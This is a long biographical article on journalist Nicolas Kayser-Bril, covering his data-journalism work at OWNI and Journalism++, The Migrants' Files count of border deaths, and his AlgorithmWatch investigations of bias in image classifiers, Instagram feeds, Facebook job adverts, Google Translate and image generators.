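# Nicolas Kayser-Bril: from French data journalism to AlgorithmWatch and independent reporting on AI

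## Data journalism in Paris and the founding of Journalism++ (2009–2019)

Nicolas Kayser-Bril is a French-German journalist and self-taught programmer who lives in Berlin. He built an early data-journalism team in Paris and ran an agency in the same field. From 2019 to 2026, he reported on automated systems for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies how these systems affect people and society. He now publishes two newsletters, Gargant'IA in French and KI-Märchen in German.

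Data journalism is reporting in which collecting, cleaning and analysing data is central to finding or telling the story. Data can be the source of a story, as when a reporter spots a pattern in a spreadsheet, or the tool for telling it, as when a reader enters an income and sees what a new budget will cost them. Paul Bradshaw, who taught journalism at Birmingham City University, drew that distinction in Gray, Bounegru and Chambers's *The Data Journalism Handbook* (2012), and added that data can be both in the same story.

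Algorithmic accountability reporting investigates what automated systems do, whom they affect and who is responsible for them. Outsiders can rarely read these systems' code, so reporters often have to produce the data first. When Kayser-Bril later investigated how Facebook decides who sees an advert, he started from an American university experiment that he realised he could repeat in Europe, according to Online Journalism Blog's *Tag Archives*.

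### How to make a data story: the price of water

One of Kayser-Bril's own projects was about the price of French tap water. Thousands of French towns buy water from a handful of companies, and his *Crowdsourcing the Price of Water* described a market that favoured the sellers. In Media.ba's interview *Nicolas Kayser-Bril*, he said that most towns had no idea what prices were, while the two largest companies knew all of them. France Libertés, a foundation campaigning on the issue, already had some of the price data and wanted to collect the rest faster.

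So from March 2011 it asked households to scan their water bills, upload them to a website that Kayser-Bril had designed with colleagues, and type in the price they paid. Other participants and the foundation's staff then checked each price against the scan. After four months, 8,500 people had signed up and the site held more than 5,000 validated bills. By late 2012, he put the number of people who had sent in a bill at close to 10,000. The data led to several articles.

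His write-up for the *Handbook* acknowledges that the points system meant to reward checking was too convoluted for the public, and that only the foundation's ten or so employees took to it. A tool for sending officials a freedom-of-information request in a few clicks produced just 100 requests. Demanding the original bill may have put people off, but it made the figures credible. He conceded that the result was not a perfect picture of the market. The sample could not be representative, because people chose whether to send in their bills and many came through a consumer magazine, *60 Millions de Consommateurs*. By his own account, the project had a political effect, as the national water bodies were sceptical about transparency at first but came round while it ran.

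### From econometrics to OWNI

Kayser-Bril has programmed since he was seven. He wanted to be a journalist but gave up on the idea and studied economics, where he learned statistics and econometrics. In 2006 and 2007 he made small applications in Flash, PHP and JavaScript. He told Media.ba that he did not know this was data journalism until others began using the term in 2008.

Kayser-Bril next made small interactive applications for *Le Monde* in 2009. Journalismfund.eu's *Nicolas Kayser-Bril* gives the date, and AlgorithmWatch's *Dr. Nicolas Kayser-Bril* mentions the same work, but neither profile names any of the applications. Before 2010, he also posted a tool on the Online Journalism Blog, where he was a contributor, under the title "I smell a government rat in my news". Readers could enter a search term and see what share of the news articles on it came from state-funded outlets. He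 argued that government-backed newsrooms counted for more as commercial ones closed, citing Agence France-Presse, which drew half its budget from state subscriptions, and Al Jazeera, which was funded by the emir of Qatar and whose coverage of Gaza he admired. The percentage did not show whether state funding had influenced the coverage, and his examples included institutions as different as Agence France-Presse and China's Xinhua.

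In February 2010 he began working full-time for 22mars, the Paris web agency behind OWNI, a news website launched in March 2009 partly in reaction to Hadopi, the French law against illegal downloading. OWNI had no subscriptions or advertising, and 22mars hoped to sell what its journalists and developers invented to other media. In Online Journalism Blog's *Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of datajournalism at Owni.fr* (2010), Kayser-Bril explained the ambition by comparing online news with video games. He said a home computer of the late 1970s could run a clone of Pong or display a news article. Thirty years later, games had changed beyond recognition, but online news was still mostly articles. He wanted one developer on the staff for every non-developer, and he coded most of his own ideas.

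His first large project there was "Where do I vote?", a Facebook application for the French regional elections of March 2010. Users could look up their own polling station and those of their friends. The application relied on the addresses of more than 35,000 polling stations, which a reluctant administration handed over partly as badly scanned PDFs. Volunteers had typed in over 7,000 of them by mid-March. He later put the total at 15,000 over three months and credited the users of a French Linux forum. The application gave voters a usable version of a public record that had, in effect, existed only on paper, though it contained no finding in the usual journalistic sense.

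### The war logs

OWNI became known outside France through WikiLeaks. In July 2010 WikiLeaks released about 92,000 American military documents on the war in Afghanistan, and within days Kayser-Bril's team had built an application for reading them. Users could filter the incidents by country, by category, or by whether civilians, allies or enemies had died or been wounded. Each record showed the raw text, a map and a table of details, and readers could rate it and comment on it. American, British and German newspapers had covered their own countries' soldiers, so an obvious use for French readers was to find the records about French troops.

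Online Journalism Blog's *A War Logs interactive* (2010) called OWNI's site an excellent technical answer to the volume of the leak, but noted that the word Afghanistan appeared nowhere on it. The page also didn't link to any reporting by OWNI's partners, *Slate.fr* and *Le Monde diplomatique*, so a visitor arriving from social media might have no idea what the documents were. Kayser-Bril accepted the criticism and promised links to background articles. In 36 hours, volunteers had also added 30 per cent to the published glossary of military abbreviations and equipment, and translated it into French.

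WikiLeaks then asked OWNI to build the public site for its next release, 400,000 documents on the war in Iraq. Professional reporters also received the leak. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *More coverage of the Bureau's Iraq investigation* (2010) describes eleven weeks of work by a team that at times numbered 20 journalists. They wrote their own software to search the logs, looked for trends and anomalies, and compared the military's entries with news reports from the time. Their work led to films for Al Jazeera and a programme on Britain's Channel 4. OWNI instead gave readers points for contributing and used their ratings to move the most interesting records to the top.

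Kayser-Bril later judged both of OWNI's war-log projects only mildly successful. Veterans of NATO operations took part in the Afghan project, and he said this led to interesting findings but did not specify them. The Iraq site drew several hundred thousand users, most of whom did not know what a "Sigact" was (a significant-activity report, the basic unit of the logs). People on a Linux forum who care about open data will type in addresses for months, but a mass audience will not do an investigator's job with raw military shorthand. He had made a similar point in 2010, when he attributed the success of such projects to finding the right community.

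### OWNI's importance and its end

A 2011 essay in La Vie des idées on why programmers and open-data advocates were turning to journalism cited OWNI alongside ProPublica and PolitiFact, two much better-funded American newsrooms. It contrasted these experiments with the common complaint that online journalists copy one another and investigate less. OWNI's reporters processed leaks and also conducted their own investigations. Sylvain Lapoix, who joined in September 2010, recalled in Cafebabel's *Profile* of the site that its fracking investigation, which included an interactive reconstruction of the technique based on engineering manuals, made OWNI the outlet people turned to on the subject.

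OWNI never found a way to pay for itself. Lapoix said a team with all the necessary skills might spend weeks on one article, and selling applications and e-books did not cover the cost. Kayser-Bril dated the decline to December 2010 and left about six months later. OWNI closed on 21 December 2012.

AlgorithmWatch, Journalismfund.eu and the European Press Prize's *Nicolas Kayser-Bril* all credit him with pioneering data-driven journalism in Europe, in such similar wording that they hardly count as separate sources. Outside judgements are a little more modest. The Austrian newspaper site derStandard.at called him one of the European pioneers in June 2012, and Lapoix, a former colleague, called him one of the field's precursors in France. These more modest descriptions seem right, because the *Guardian* in Britain had already asked its readers to comb through MPs' expense claims, and OWNI took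 the points system for its Iraq site from that project.

### His part in *The Data Journalism Handbook*

The *Handbook* began at a workshop in London in 2011 and appeared in July 2012. AlgorithmWatch describes Kayser-Bril as one of the book's main authors, while Journalismfund.eu describes him as one of its main contributors. The book credits three other people as editors and lists him alphabetically among 71 contributors. He wrote at least four pieces, which is a lot for a book of that kind, so "main contributor" is fair, but the credits do not support "main author".

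Two of the four are short accounts of failure. After the WikiLeaks releases, he and his colleagues tried to publish the French army's archives on the Algerian War the same way. They photographed about 10,000 pages in a few weeks, got poor results from text-recognition software, and learned that the ministry would withhold the most interesting boxes and forbade republication of the rest. They shelved the project. In the other, he asked the Paris authorities for their restaurant hygiene inspections. The commission that rules on such requests ordered the release, but the administration asked for two more months and then did nothing. Going to court would have cost about €5,000, and the open-data advocates he asked for help did not want to harm their relations with official programmes.

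The fourth piece, Kayser-Bril's *Become Data Literate in 3 Simple Steps*, comes closest to a statement of method from these years. He tells reporters to ask how the data was collected, what there is to learn from it, and how reliable it is. His example for the first question is French drug offences, which rose fourfold in 15 years while consumption stayed flat. He explains that police officers judged on their clearance rate have a strong incentive to record cannabis smokers, since such cases need no investigation. For the second, he uses a headline that night work doubles the risk of multiple sclerosis. If one German in 1,000 develops the disease, doubling the risk means two in 1,000, so a night worker's extra risk is one in 1,000. For the third, he uses studies of tea and health. If wealthier people drink more tea and also live more healthily, a study that doesn't account for income may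 only show that the rich are healthier.

He had faced the first question himself in "100 Years of World Cuisine", a photographic display of the victims of 25 conflicts that he made with the photographer Marion Kotlarski. The pair found that a war's death toll, which news reports tend to give as a single number, depended on when and where one decided the war had begun and ended. The toll of the Yugoslav wars, for instance, depended on whether it included the roughly 200 victims in Macedonia in 2001. They published a long list of explanations with the picture.

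By 2016 he thought such lessons were not enough. He argued in *Don't ask too much from data literacy* (2016) that journalists need a reason to use data before they need the skills. This fits what he had seen as a trainer in Bosnia, France, Senegal and Lithuania, where reporters found it hard to accept that numbers could help them tell better stories.

The first *Handbook* was translated into more than a dozen languages, according to Bounegru and Gray in the second *Data Journalism Handbook* (2021). The new edition has no chapter by Kayser-Bril, but it has a part on investigating platforms and algorithms, the field he had moved into by then. Bounegru and Gray also record that data journalism had acquired its own job titles, prizes and courses. In 2012 Kayser-Bril had expected the label to disappear within a few years, reasoning that nobody speaks of telephone journalism.

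### Journalism++

Kayser-Bril founded Journalism++ in 2011 with Anne-Lise Bouyer and Pierre Romera, who had also worked at OWNI, and served as its chief executive. OWNI had tried to run a publication and sell its inventions on the side. Journalism++ had no publication and sold consulting, training and programming to newsrooms. Its slogan, quoted in Online Journalism Blog's *News:rewired* (2012), was about accompanying newsrooms towards "the web of data".

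The *New York Times* had its own statisticians, developers and designers. Other papers might afford a developer or two, and many would only teach their reporters the basics, so they needed a company like Journalism++ for projects that required serious programming. Kayser-Bril did not think reporters should fill the gap by learning to do everything, although he came fairly close to doing so himself. He told derStandard.at that the journalist who is also developer, statistician and designer was "a dream for shareholders", but that reporters ought to know the basics of code, as a television journalist knows roughly how a camera works.

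In the same interview he said that after months of trial and "(lots of) errors" the founders had redesigned the company as an incubator, which would carry out clients' projects and develop its own. One of its own was Feowl, an open-source platform, with funding from the International Press Institute, that polled people in Cameroon by text message to collect data on power cuts. The company also helped develop Datawrapper, a tool journalists use to make charts, though Mirko Lorenz led the project and Gregor Aisch wrote the software. Journalism++ also hosted its version of the *Handbook* for French readers, the *Guide du datajournalisme 1.0 BETA*, which had additional French contributors, including Romera.

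From 2013 Journalism++ grew into a network of agencies under one name. Jens Finnäs and Peter Grensund opened the Stockholm branch that year, and others followed in Amsterdam, Porto, Cologne and São Paulo. Together they could take on cross-border projects, most prominently The Migrants' Files, a count of deaths among people trying to reach or stay in Europe.

The founders' involvement in Journalism++ ended in spring 2017. In *Journalism++ enters a new era*, Finnäs (2017) announced that the Paris and Berlin offices would close and that Stockholm and Porto would keep using the name. The only reason he gave was that Kayser-Bril, Romera and Bouyer had "decided to move on".

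Kayser-Bril went freelance. The European Data Journalism Network, a group of European newsrooms that published his articles in 2018 and 2019, describes him in its author note as a developer, data-driven journalist and trainer. He has also taught at journalism schools in France, Switzerland and Russia. At his earlier training week in Bosnia, participants phoned public authorities for data, cleaned it, mapped and charted it, and had original stories ready to publish by the end.

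## The Migrants' Files and the count of deaths at Europe's borders (2013–2016)

In 2012 Greece built a fence on its border with Turkey to stop people arriving by land. The Migrants' Files began when Kayser-Bril and some fellow journalists wanted to know how many were coming by sea as a result. They found that no European institution, international organisation or member state was collecting figures on how many people died trying to reach Europe, as he explained in Nieman Lab's *Collaborating across borders* (2015). In *The Migrants Files*, a post for an Oxford law blog, Kayser-Bril (2014) quoted one public official's explanation: dead migrants "aren't migrating anymore, so why care?"

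The group started work in August 2013. Two months later more than 360 people drowned off the Italian island of Lampedusa, and European leaders began discussing deaths at sea. Journalismfund.eu, which finances cross-border reporting, gave the project €7,280 in November, according to Journalismfund's *The Migrant Files*.

Kayser-Bril assembled and led the team, and Journalism++ coordinated the work. The other nine members were Jacopo Ottaviani, Sylke Gruhnwald, Jean-Marc Manach, Jens Finnäs, Daniele Grasso, Katerina Stavroula, Alessio Cimarelli, Andrea Nelson Mauro and Alice Kohli. Most were freelancers who knew each other from Twitter and informal networks. They spoke six languages, worked in English over Skype and the planning tool Trello, and never met in person. Kayser-Bril thought they could do so much with so little money because they worked together as individuals and didn't have to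 negotiate with anyone's bosses.

Ottaviani told Nieman Lab that the grant, split six ways, came nowhere near covering the work. Some of the northern European members sold their stories several times and broke even, but those in southern Europe had less luck, and Journalism++ recovered little of its costs.

### How the team counted

The team started from three existing lists of deaths kept by volunteers and researchers. United for Intercultural Action, a network of more than 550 organisations, had documented about 17,000 deaths between 1993 and 2012. The Italian journalist Gabriele Del Grande had recorded more than 19,000 since 1988 on his blog, Fortress Europe. The third source was Puls, a University of Helsinki project for the European Commission's research centre. The team also followed news reports, government publications and testimony. It counted deaths from 1 January 2000 onward.

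Each list had its own structure, so the records were inconsistent. *The Migrants' Files*, by Ottaviani, Gruhnwald and colleagues, describes how the journalists cleaned them with OpenRefine, a free program for finding and fixing inconsistencies in large tables. They then moved the data to Detective.io, a web-based database for investigations that Kayser-Bril's team had built. Each entry covered one incident, with its date, coordinates, cause, and number of dead and missing. Where the sources allowed, the journalists added the victims' names, ages, genders and nationalities.

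Sixteen data-journalism students at the University of Bologna checked more than 250 incidents early on. Later the team sampled events from the database to estimate how many contained errors. Katoikos' *Thousands of migrants die every year trying to cross into Europe* reported that the error rate was falling but gave no figure.

Merging lists that covered the same shipwrecks produced duplicates, which the journalists removed by hand. Uncertain tolls were harder to handle. A boat that capsized off Zuwara, Libya, in August 2015 was reportedly carrying 600 to 700 people. Rescuers saved about 400 and found 25 bodies. The database lists 25 dead and 200 missing, a total of 225, although the reported numbers allow for anything from 200 to 300. Separate columns for the dead and the missing at least let users see how many people in a total were counted from recovered bodies rather than by subtracting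 from the number on board.

The team also had to decide which deaths to count. It included people who died trying to stay in Europe as well as those trying to reach it, so it counted suicides in detention centres and some deaths after deportation. Deaths in the Sahara were more doubtful, because someone travelling from Nigeria to Libya may never have meant to go further. Kayser-Bril told WAN-IFRA, the newspaper publishers' association, that the team flagged such cases. By the final version of the database, the team defined Europe as the Schengen area and the United Kingdom. This excluded people who had died trying to reach Mayotte, a French island in the Indian Ocean. The team estimated that there were roughly 20,000 of them, almost as many deaths as the project had announced in its first publication.

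### The first results and the death rates

On 31 March 2014, *L'Espresso*, RadioBubble, *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, *Sydsvenskan*, *Le Monde diplomatique* and *El Confidencial* published the findings. The total was more than 23,000 people dead or missing since 2000. It had passed 28,000 by April 2015, and Splinter's *Data journalists are tracking the real numbers of refugees who have died* gave a figure of 31,478 for the period up to November 2015.

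Kayser-Bril wrote that the first total, 23,000, was 50 per cent higher than previous estimates. It is about a fifth higher than Del Grande's published total and a third higher than United's, but both of those lists start before 2000. Comparing only the years since 2000 would show a wider gap, so 50 per cent is plausible.

The team also compared the danger of different routes by dividing the recorded deaths on each route by the number of people whom Frontex, the EU's border agency, had detected there. This gave 2 deaths per 100 detections on the way to the Canary Islands and 6 per 100 near Malta and Lampedusa.

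Deaths and arrivals are both hard to count. A boat that sinks without survivors may leave no trace in any source, which makes the death rate too low. Frontex's figures leave out people who enter undetected, which makes the rate too high. If Frontex had missed half of those who arrived near Lampedusa, the true rate would be 3 deaths per 100 arrivals. The agency also records where people cross a border, which is not always where they were heading, so the researchers had to assign each death to the route they thought fit best.

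An average over many years also hides sudden changes. *Counting migrants' deaths at the border* (Heller and Pécoud, 2018) describes a later study of the central Mediterranean that used United Nations figures for arrivals and deaths. Between January and April 2014, about 26,600 people crossed and 60 died. In the same months of 2015, after Italy ended its large rescue operation Mare Nostrum, almost as many people crossed and 1,687 died.

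Kayser-Bril concluded from the project's rates that EU states were pushing people towards more dangerous routes by closing the safer ones. The Greek figures partly support him. Detections on the land border with Turkey fell from more than 55,500 in 2011 to just over 12,000 in 2013, while detections on the sea route rose from under 1,500 to over 11,000. Some people evidently switched to boats, and this is about as close as the project came to answering its original question. But the rise at sea was less than a quarter of the fall on land, so most of the people no longer detected on land had gone elsewhere, stayed put or crossed unseen.

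Kayser-Bril was less careful when he spoke to WAN-IFRA in 2016. He said that a person crossing from Libya to Italy, for example, used to have a one in 10,000 chance of dying, and that the Greek fence had raised this to one in 100. The project's own rate for the waters around Lampedusa was already six in 100 in 2014, and it is unclear how a fence in Greece would have caused more deaths off Libya.

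### The money spent on both sides of the border

For its second investigation, published in June 2015, the consortium grew to more than 20 journalists and programmers. They looked at what European states paid to keep people out and what migrants paid to get in. *The Migrants Files* (2015) put the cost of deportations since 2000 at €11.3 billion at least, and migrants' payments for the journey to Europe at €16 billion. A later summary, Journalismfund's *The migrant files*, gives slightly higher figures of €12.6 billion and €17 billion.

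Only Belgium kept a record of what its deportations cost. Sweden, for instance, tracked transport but not detention. So the team collected the estimates it could find, mostly in parliamentary reports, and took the median for each country to keep extreme values from distorting the result. One French report from 2008, for example, put the cost of a single deportation at over €20,000. The team then averaged the medians, which came to about €4,000 per person, and multiplied the average by the number of people who had left.

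In its method notes, *Taxpayers pay close to €1 billion a year to deport migrants*, the team admits that the estimates "remain of poor quality". Some countries had up to four different official counts for the same year. The team still calls the total a lower bound, because it leaves out overheads, some missing years and transfers between European countries. That claim is doubtful because no Europe-wide count of forced deportations existed, so the team used a statistic that also includes people who left voluntarily. Forced removals are by far the most expensive kind, and applying their cost to everyone could easily make the total too high.

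The smuggling estimate is harder to assess. The project estimated that 1.2 million people had entered Europe without papers by land and sea since 2000. If the €16 billion covers only them, they paid about €13,000 each on average. Yet the project reported Mediterranean boat fares of around €700 in the hold, where sub-Saharan Africans tended to travel, and €2,000 on deck. The rest would have to come from other stages of the journey or from much more expensive routes.

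The figures for border technology are more reliable, since they come from identifiable contracts and grants. The team examined 39 research projects, worth €225 million in total, that the EU or the European Space Agency had financed between 2002 and 2013. The projects included border-patrol robots and artificial noses for detecting people. Of the arms manufacturers involved, Thales took part in 18 projects, Finmeccanica in 16 and Airbus in ten.

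The investigation also touched on Eurodac, a European database that matches asylum seekers' fingerprints. Kayser-Bril would later cover systems of this kind full-time. The consortium reported that false matches led to at least ten wrongful deportations a year. An anonymous employee of a scanner manufacturer told the team that every device is set to allow a certain share of false hits, but could not reveal the setting for Eurodac. The employee's account explains how false matches could happen, but not how many people they affected.

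### Prizes and criticism

The count of deaths won a Data Journalism Award in 2014 as the best story on a single topic. It then won the European Press Prize's Innovation Award, worth €10,000, which the team received in Copenhagen on 13 April 2015, according to Journalismfund (2015). The funder's project page dates the second award to 2014, but the European Press Prize lists it under 2015. Ottaviani hoped the money would pay for reporting from the places where people were arriving, because the work so far had been about data and hardly about individuals. In 2016 the prize money was paying for the newsletter and database upkeep.

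Researchers had reservations about any count that relies on news reports. The International Organization for Migration's *Fatal Journeys* (2014) names The Migrants' Files among several lists of this kind. Journalists tend to cover large shipwrecks and miss incidents with one or two victims, and they often move on before anyone knows the final toll. Reports can also be wrong. An Australian database had to delete 350 presumed deaths when a vessel reported missing by the media turned up.

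*Deaths at the borders database* (Last, Mirto and colleagues, 2017) points to a risk of counting people twice if one reporter covers those missing from a wreck and another covers the bodies that fishermen later find in their nets. Last and colleagues instead searched 563 death registries in Spain, Gibraltar, Italy, Malta and Greece. They found 3,188 deaths from 1990 to 2013, a small fraction of the journalists' total. The two figures measure different things, because the registries include only people whose bodies reached the authorities in those countries, and the bodies of most people who drown in the open sea never do.

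The journalists had acknowledged the same problem. Ottaviani and colleagues wrote that it was virtually impossible to connect a body on a beach with a shipwreck days or weeks earlier. They still considered their total conservative because many deaths leave no evidence. They were probably right, although they could not measure whether the unrecorded deaths outnumbered the double-counted ones.

### From a journalists' database to IOM's

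IOM was also the most important user of the data. In September 2014 it published an estimate of at least 22,400 deaths on the way to Europe since 2000, based on The Migrants' Files and supplemented with its own figures for 2014. It excluded deaths in detention, after deportation and in the Sahara. Its total included about 3,000 deaths from the first nine months of 2014, most of them after the journalists' first publication, so the narrower definition probably removed several thousand cases.

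IOM's permanent database, the Missing Migrants Project, does cover people who die in Africa on their way to another country, but it still leaves out deaths in detention, during deportation and after a forced return. Heller and Pécoud object to these exclusions because they omit many of the people who die under a state's direct control, the deaths that embarrass governments most. They also note that IOM helps states control migration, for example by running return programmes. But they describe its data as high in quality and frequently updated, a standard that a handful of freelancers could not have kept up for long.

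Kayser-Bril's team stopped updating its database on 24 June 2016. Journalism++'s *The Migrants’ Files* (2016) explains that IOM and others were now collecting the data and many news outlets were reporting it regularly. WAN-IFRA credited the project with causing both IOM and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, to set up their databases. The project can't have prompted UNHCR to start counting, as the agency had kept an unpublished tally since 2005. IOM traces its research to the Lampedusa disaster, but the journalists' data provided most of the historical figures for its first European estimate. Ottaviani's claim that they had "shocked the system a little bit" seems about right.

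IOM's count has since become the standard one, though it is still not a government register. It recorded at least 8,938 deaths on migration routes worldwide in 2024, the highest annual figure it had recorded, according to EMN Belgium, part of a European network on migration data. The totals still depend heavily on who is counting. For the Atlantic route to the Canary Islands in 2024, IOM counted 1,142 deaths and the Spanish organisation Caminando Fronteras counted 9,757, according to a University of Oxford (2025) blog post. IOM relies mainly on media reports there, while Caminando Fronteras also gathers testimony from survivors.

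## Investigating automated systems at AlgorithmWatch (2019–2026)

In 2019, Kayser-Bril joined AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns as well as publishing journalism. On its website, AlgorithmWatch asks people to report cases in which software may have treated them unfairly over a loan, a flat or a job, and it lobbies the EU to give researchers access to platforms' data. He was therefore investigating companies for an organisation with a public position on how to regulate them. He usually published his data or code so that readers could check the results.

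The Next Web (2020) called Kayser-Bril a reporter at AlgorithmWatch in June 2020. He later became head of journalism, but his AlgorithmWatch profile doesn't say when. In the biography on his German newsletter's site, he says he was responsible for the organisation's investigations from 2019 to 2026.

Several of his later experiments appeared in Automated Society, AlgorithmWatch's fortnightly newsletter on automated decision-making in Europe. AlgorithmWatch also set up a fellowship in algorithmic accountability reporting. More than 100 people applied, and an article on his AlgorithmWatch profile page describes the first six fellows as journalists, academics and a civil society activist. The page also lists essays on subjects from artificial butter to the AI bubble, and conventional reporting, such as interviews with three Wolt couriers whose experience did not always match the company's transparency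 report.

### Testing a system from outside

A reporter can produce data about a system from outside by feeding it inputs and examining the outputs. In the simplest test, the reporter changes one thing about the input, keeps everything else the same and compares the outputs. If the system always produces the same output for the same input, any difference must come from that change.

In *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, Kayser-Bril (2020) reported that Google Vision, a service that labels the contents of pictures, labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". Because the pictures showed different people, they differed in more than skin colour. Kayser-Bril later described a comparison that is better evidence in *Image classification algorithms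 at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. Google Vision labelled a dark-skinned hand with an infrared thermometer "gun", but labelled the same hand with a light overlay "tool".

Google apologised and raised the level of certainty required for the label "gun". It said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, and no evidence of systemic bias. Both sides could be right, because one altered picture can show that a lighter hand could change the label, but not how often this happens.

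The later article began with a Berlin lawyer whose iPhone had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". Kayser-Bril tried cartoon characters in Google Vision and found that darkening their skin usually made the software label them as animals. He conceded that nobody could identify the cause without an independent audit, and that the iPhone had also labelled a white colleague's children "Animal". Yet he concluded that the labels continued two centuries of institutional racism, which is a claim about the cause.

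### What Instagram showed its users

Some people who advertise on Instagram suspected that their followers saw their pictures only when they posed in swimwear. In June 2020 Kayser-Bril published an investigation of this with three other journalists. The European Data Journalism Network's page *Édouard Richard* lists them as Judith Duportail, Kira Schacht and Richard. They compared what a group of professionals posted with what Instagram showed their followers, rather than making up test pictures.

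Volunteers followed some of these professionals and installed a browser add-on that opened Instagram at regular intervals and recorded the posts at the top of their feeds. In *Undress or fail*, Kayser-Bril reported results for 26 volunteers and 37 professionals from 12 countries. The professionals had published 1,737 posts with photos between February and May. Posts with women in bikinis or underwear were 54 per cent more likely to appear in the feeds than their share of all posts would predict, and posts with bare-chested men were 28 per cent more likely. Pictures of food or landscapes were about 60 per cent less likely to appear.

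*Undress or fail* (Schacht, 2020), the methods paper behind the article, sets out the calculation for a slightly larger sample. Women in bikinis or underwear featured in 13.3 per cent of the posts published and 20.8 per cent of the posts that the volunteers saw, a share 56 per cent higher. By Schacht's counts, each of these posts appeared in the volunteers' feeds about 2.5 times on average, compared with 1.6 times for posts in general. The team had expected the effect for women only, but found it for men too.

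Each volunteer followed just three accounts, and a few volunteers supplied much of the data. If those few followed people who post a lot of swimwear, the ratio would rise even if Instagram did not favour such posts. Schacht therefore repeated the calculation for each volunteer separately, and about a third did not show the pattern. Her significance test also treated every sighting as independent, although the same 549 posts accounted for more than 3,000 sightings, so it overstated the certainty of the result. The team identified bare skin with Google Vision, the service whose labels Kayser-Bril had criticised two months earlier.

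The pattern was probably real for most of these volunteers, but its cause is less clear. Facebook, which owns Instagram, called the research flawed and said it ranked posts by what users had shown an interest in, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". Kayser-Bril pointed to a 2015 Facebook patent that lists a person's "state of undress" among the factors that could be used to predict a picture's popularity, but the patent doesn't prove that Instagram used this factor. On Twitter he suggested that a minority of users treat Instagram as free soft porn and that the software picks up their behaviour and promotes such pictures to everyone. That is plausible, and a system that favours whatever gets many likes would have this effect without detecting skin.

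The article also made the stronger claim that people who refuse to show their bodies dramatically reduce their audience, but 26 volunteers are too few to establish that.

AlgorithmWatch kept the project going, and about 1,500 people installed the add-on over 14 months. This was the larger sample Schacht had said she needed. The data also showed that politicians probably reached more people if they left text out of their posts, and Facebook disputed this finding too.

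In early May 2021 Facebook asked for a meeting. According to AlgorithmWatch, the company objected that its terms of service forbid automated data collection, and said it would move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter. It also argued that the add-on broke EU data protection law by collecting pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that the volunteers were only sharing their own feeds and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival. But on 13 July it decided to end the project and delete the data it had collected, because it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. Media partners kept anonymised copies. AlgorithmWatch made the dispute public in August, after Facebook had shut down the accounts of New York University researchers studying its adverts. AlgorithmWatch did not say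 in its statement what part Kayser-Bril played.

### Job adverts and translations

In 2020, Kayser-Bril tested Facebook's adverts by repeating an American experiment from Northeastern University. Researchers there had shown a year earlier that Facebook chooses an advert's audience by gender and race even when the advertiser does not ask it to. Kayser-Bril told Fillis (2020), in *There are still many questions that are not answered*, that he and the German data journalist Moritz Zajonz got a budget of €1,200 from Journalismfund.eu and did not spend all of it.

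The two advertised six kinds of job on Facebook and Google in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. They targeted the adverts only by location, which is compulsory. They chose jobs with a strong gender stereotype but a more mixed workforce, such as nursing, and avoided those done almost exclusively by women, such as midwifery. The adverts linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed, because Kayser-Bril thought it unethical to advertise fake ones.

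AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* reports that in Germany, Facebook showed the advert for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women, so 93 per cent of the audience was male. It showed the advert for childcare workers, which ran at the same time, to 6,456 women and 258 men.

These two adverts differed in both wording and picture, so the pair ran variations of the truck advert in France to test each factor separately. They tried a gender-neutral job title, then a feminine one, then a photograph of a country road, and finally one of cosmetics. The audience changed mostly with the picture. The imbalance was also present from the start of each advert's run, before many people had had a chance to click, so Facebook was predicting who would be interested, probably from how people had reacted to similar adverts.

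On Google the gap between the adverts was never more than 20 percentage points, and in Germany women saw the truck advert most. This doesn't show that Google discriminates less than Facebook. Kayser-Bril thought the difference was probably due to bidding, because Google made the journalists set a maximum price per click, while Facebook let them leave the bid to the platform.

Neither company answered his questions. Google suspended the advertising account a few days after receiving them. Facebook asked for all the data and the names of the journalists involved, which he refused to hand over. It had already stopped all the Spanish adverts as a get-rich-quick scheme and two Polish ones as political.

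The European test could not rule out that qualifications explained the gap in who saw the adverts, since truck drivers need a special licence and most people who hold one are men. Researchers at the University of Southern California later controlled for this by pairing jobs with identical requirements, such as delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) reports that Facebook still showed the adverts to different audiences. Qualifications are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in Germany. Lawyers told AlgorithmWatch that Facebook's practice amounted to indirect discrimination under European law, but a woman who never sees an advert has little chance of proving it.

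In another test from 2020, Kayser-Bril used Google Translate to translate the masculine and feminine forms of 11 occupations between German, French, Italian, Spanish and Polish, in every direction. He reported in *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* that 182 of the 440 translations were wrong, mostly because a feminine word had become masculine. Google had marked 68 of the wrong translations as verified.

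Google said it lacked enough texts to translate directly between many pairs of languages, so it went through English, where most nouns have no gender. This explains why the original gender was lost, but not why a different one replaced it. Google Translate turned the German word for a male nurse into the French word for a female one, and a female president into a male one in Italian. If the software had defaulted to the masculine, the nurse would have stayed a man. Stereotypes in the translated texts are a better explanation, at least for the nurse. Kayser-Bril tested only isolated words and noted that Google often got the gender right when nearby words made it clear.

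### Image generators and chatbots

Generative AI makes such comparisons harder because the same instruction can produce a different result each time. A tester has to repeat every request many times to tell a pattern from chance.

In late 2023 Kayser-Bril and his colleague Naiara Bellio gave the same instructions to the image generators MidJourney, Kandinsky (a Russian model) and Adobe Firefly. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* shows the pictures for four of these instructions. When asked for a presidential candidate, MidJourney produced only white American men. When asked for a doctor from Ghana on a children's cancer ward in Oslo, none of the three generators showed a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child, even with 16 attempts each. Adobe had promised to counter bias, and Firefly seemed to rewrite users' instructions to vary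 skin colour and gender.

A much larger test followed before the European elections of 2024. In *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril described 8,700 images made with DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 and MidJourney 6. The prompts, written in English and German, asked for every German candidate of the main democratic parties by name in four everyday situations, such as giving a speech. OpenAI had announced that DALL·E would decline to depict real people, including candidates, but only 40 images failed to generate across all three tools. Hardly any of the pictures resembled the politicians, though. Several candidates were relieved, and Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, was amused to be depicted as a goose.

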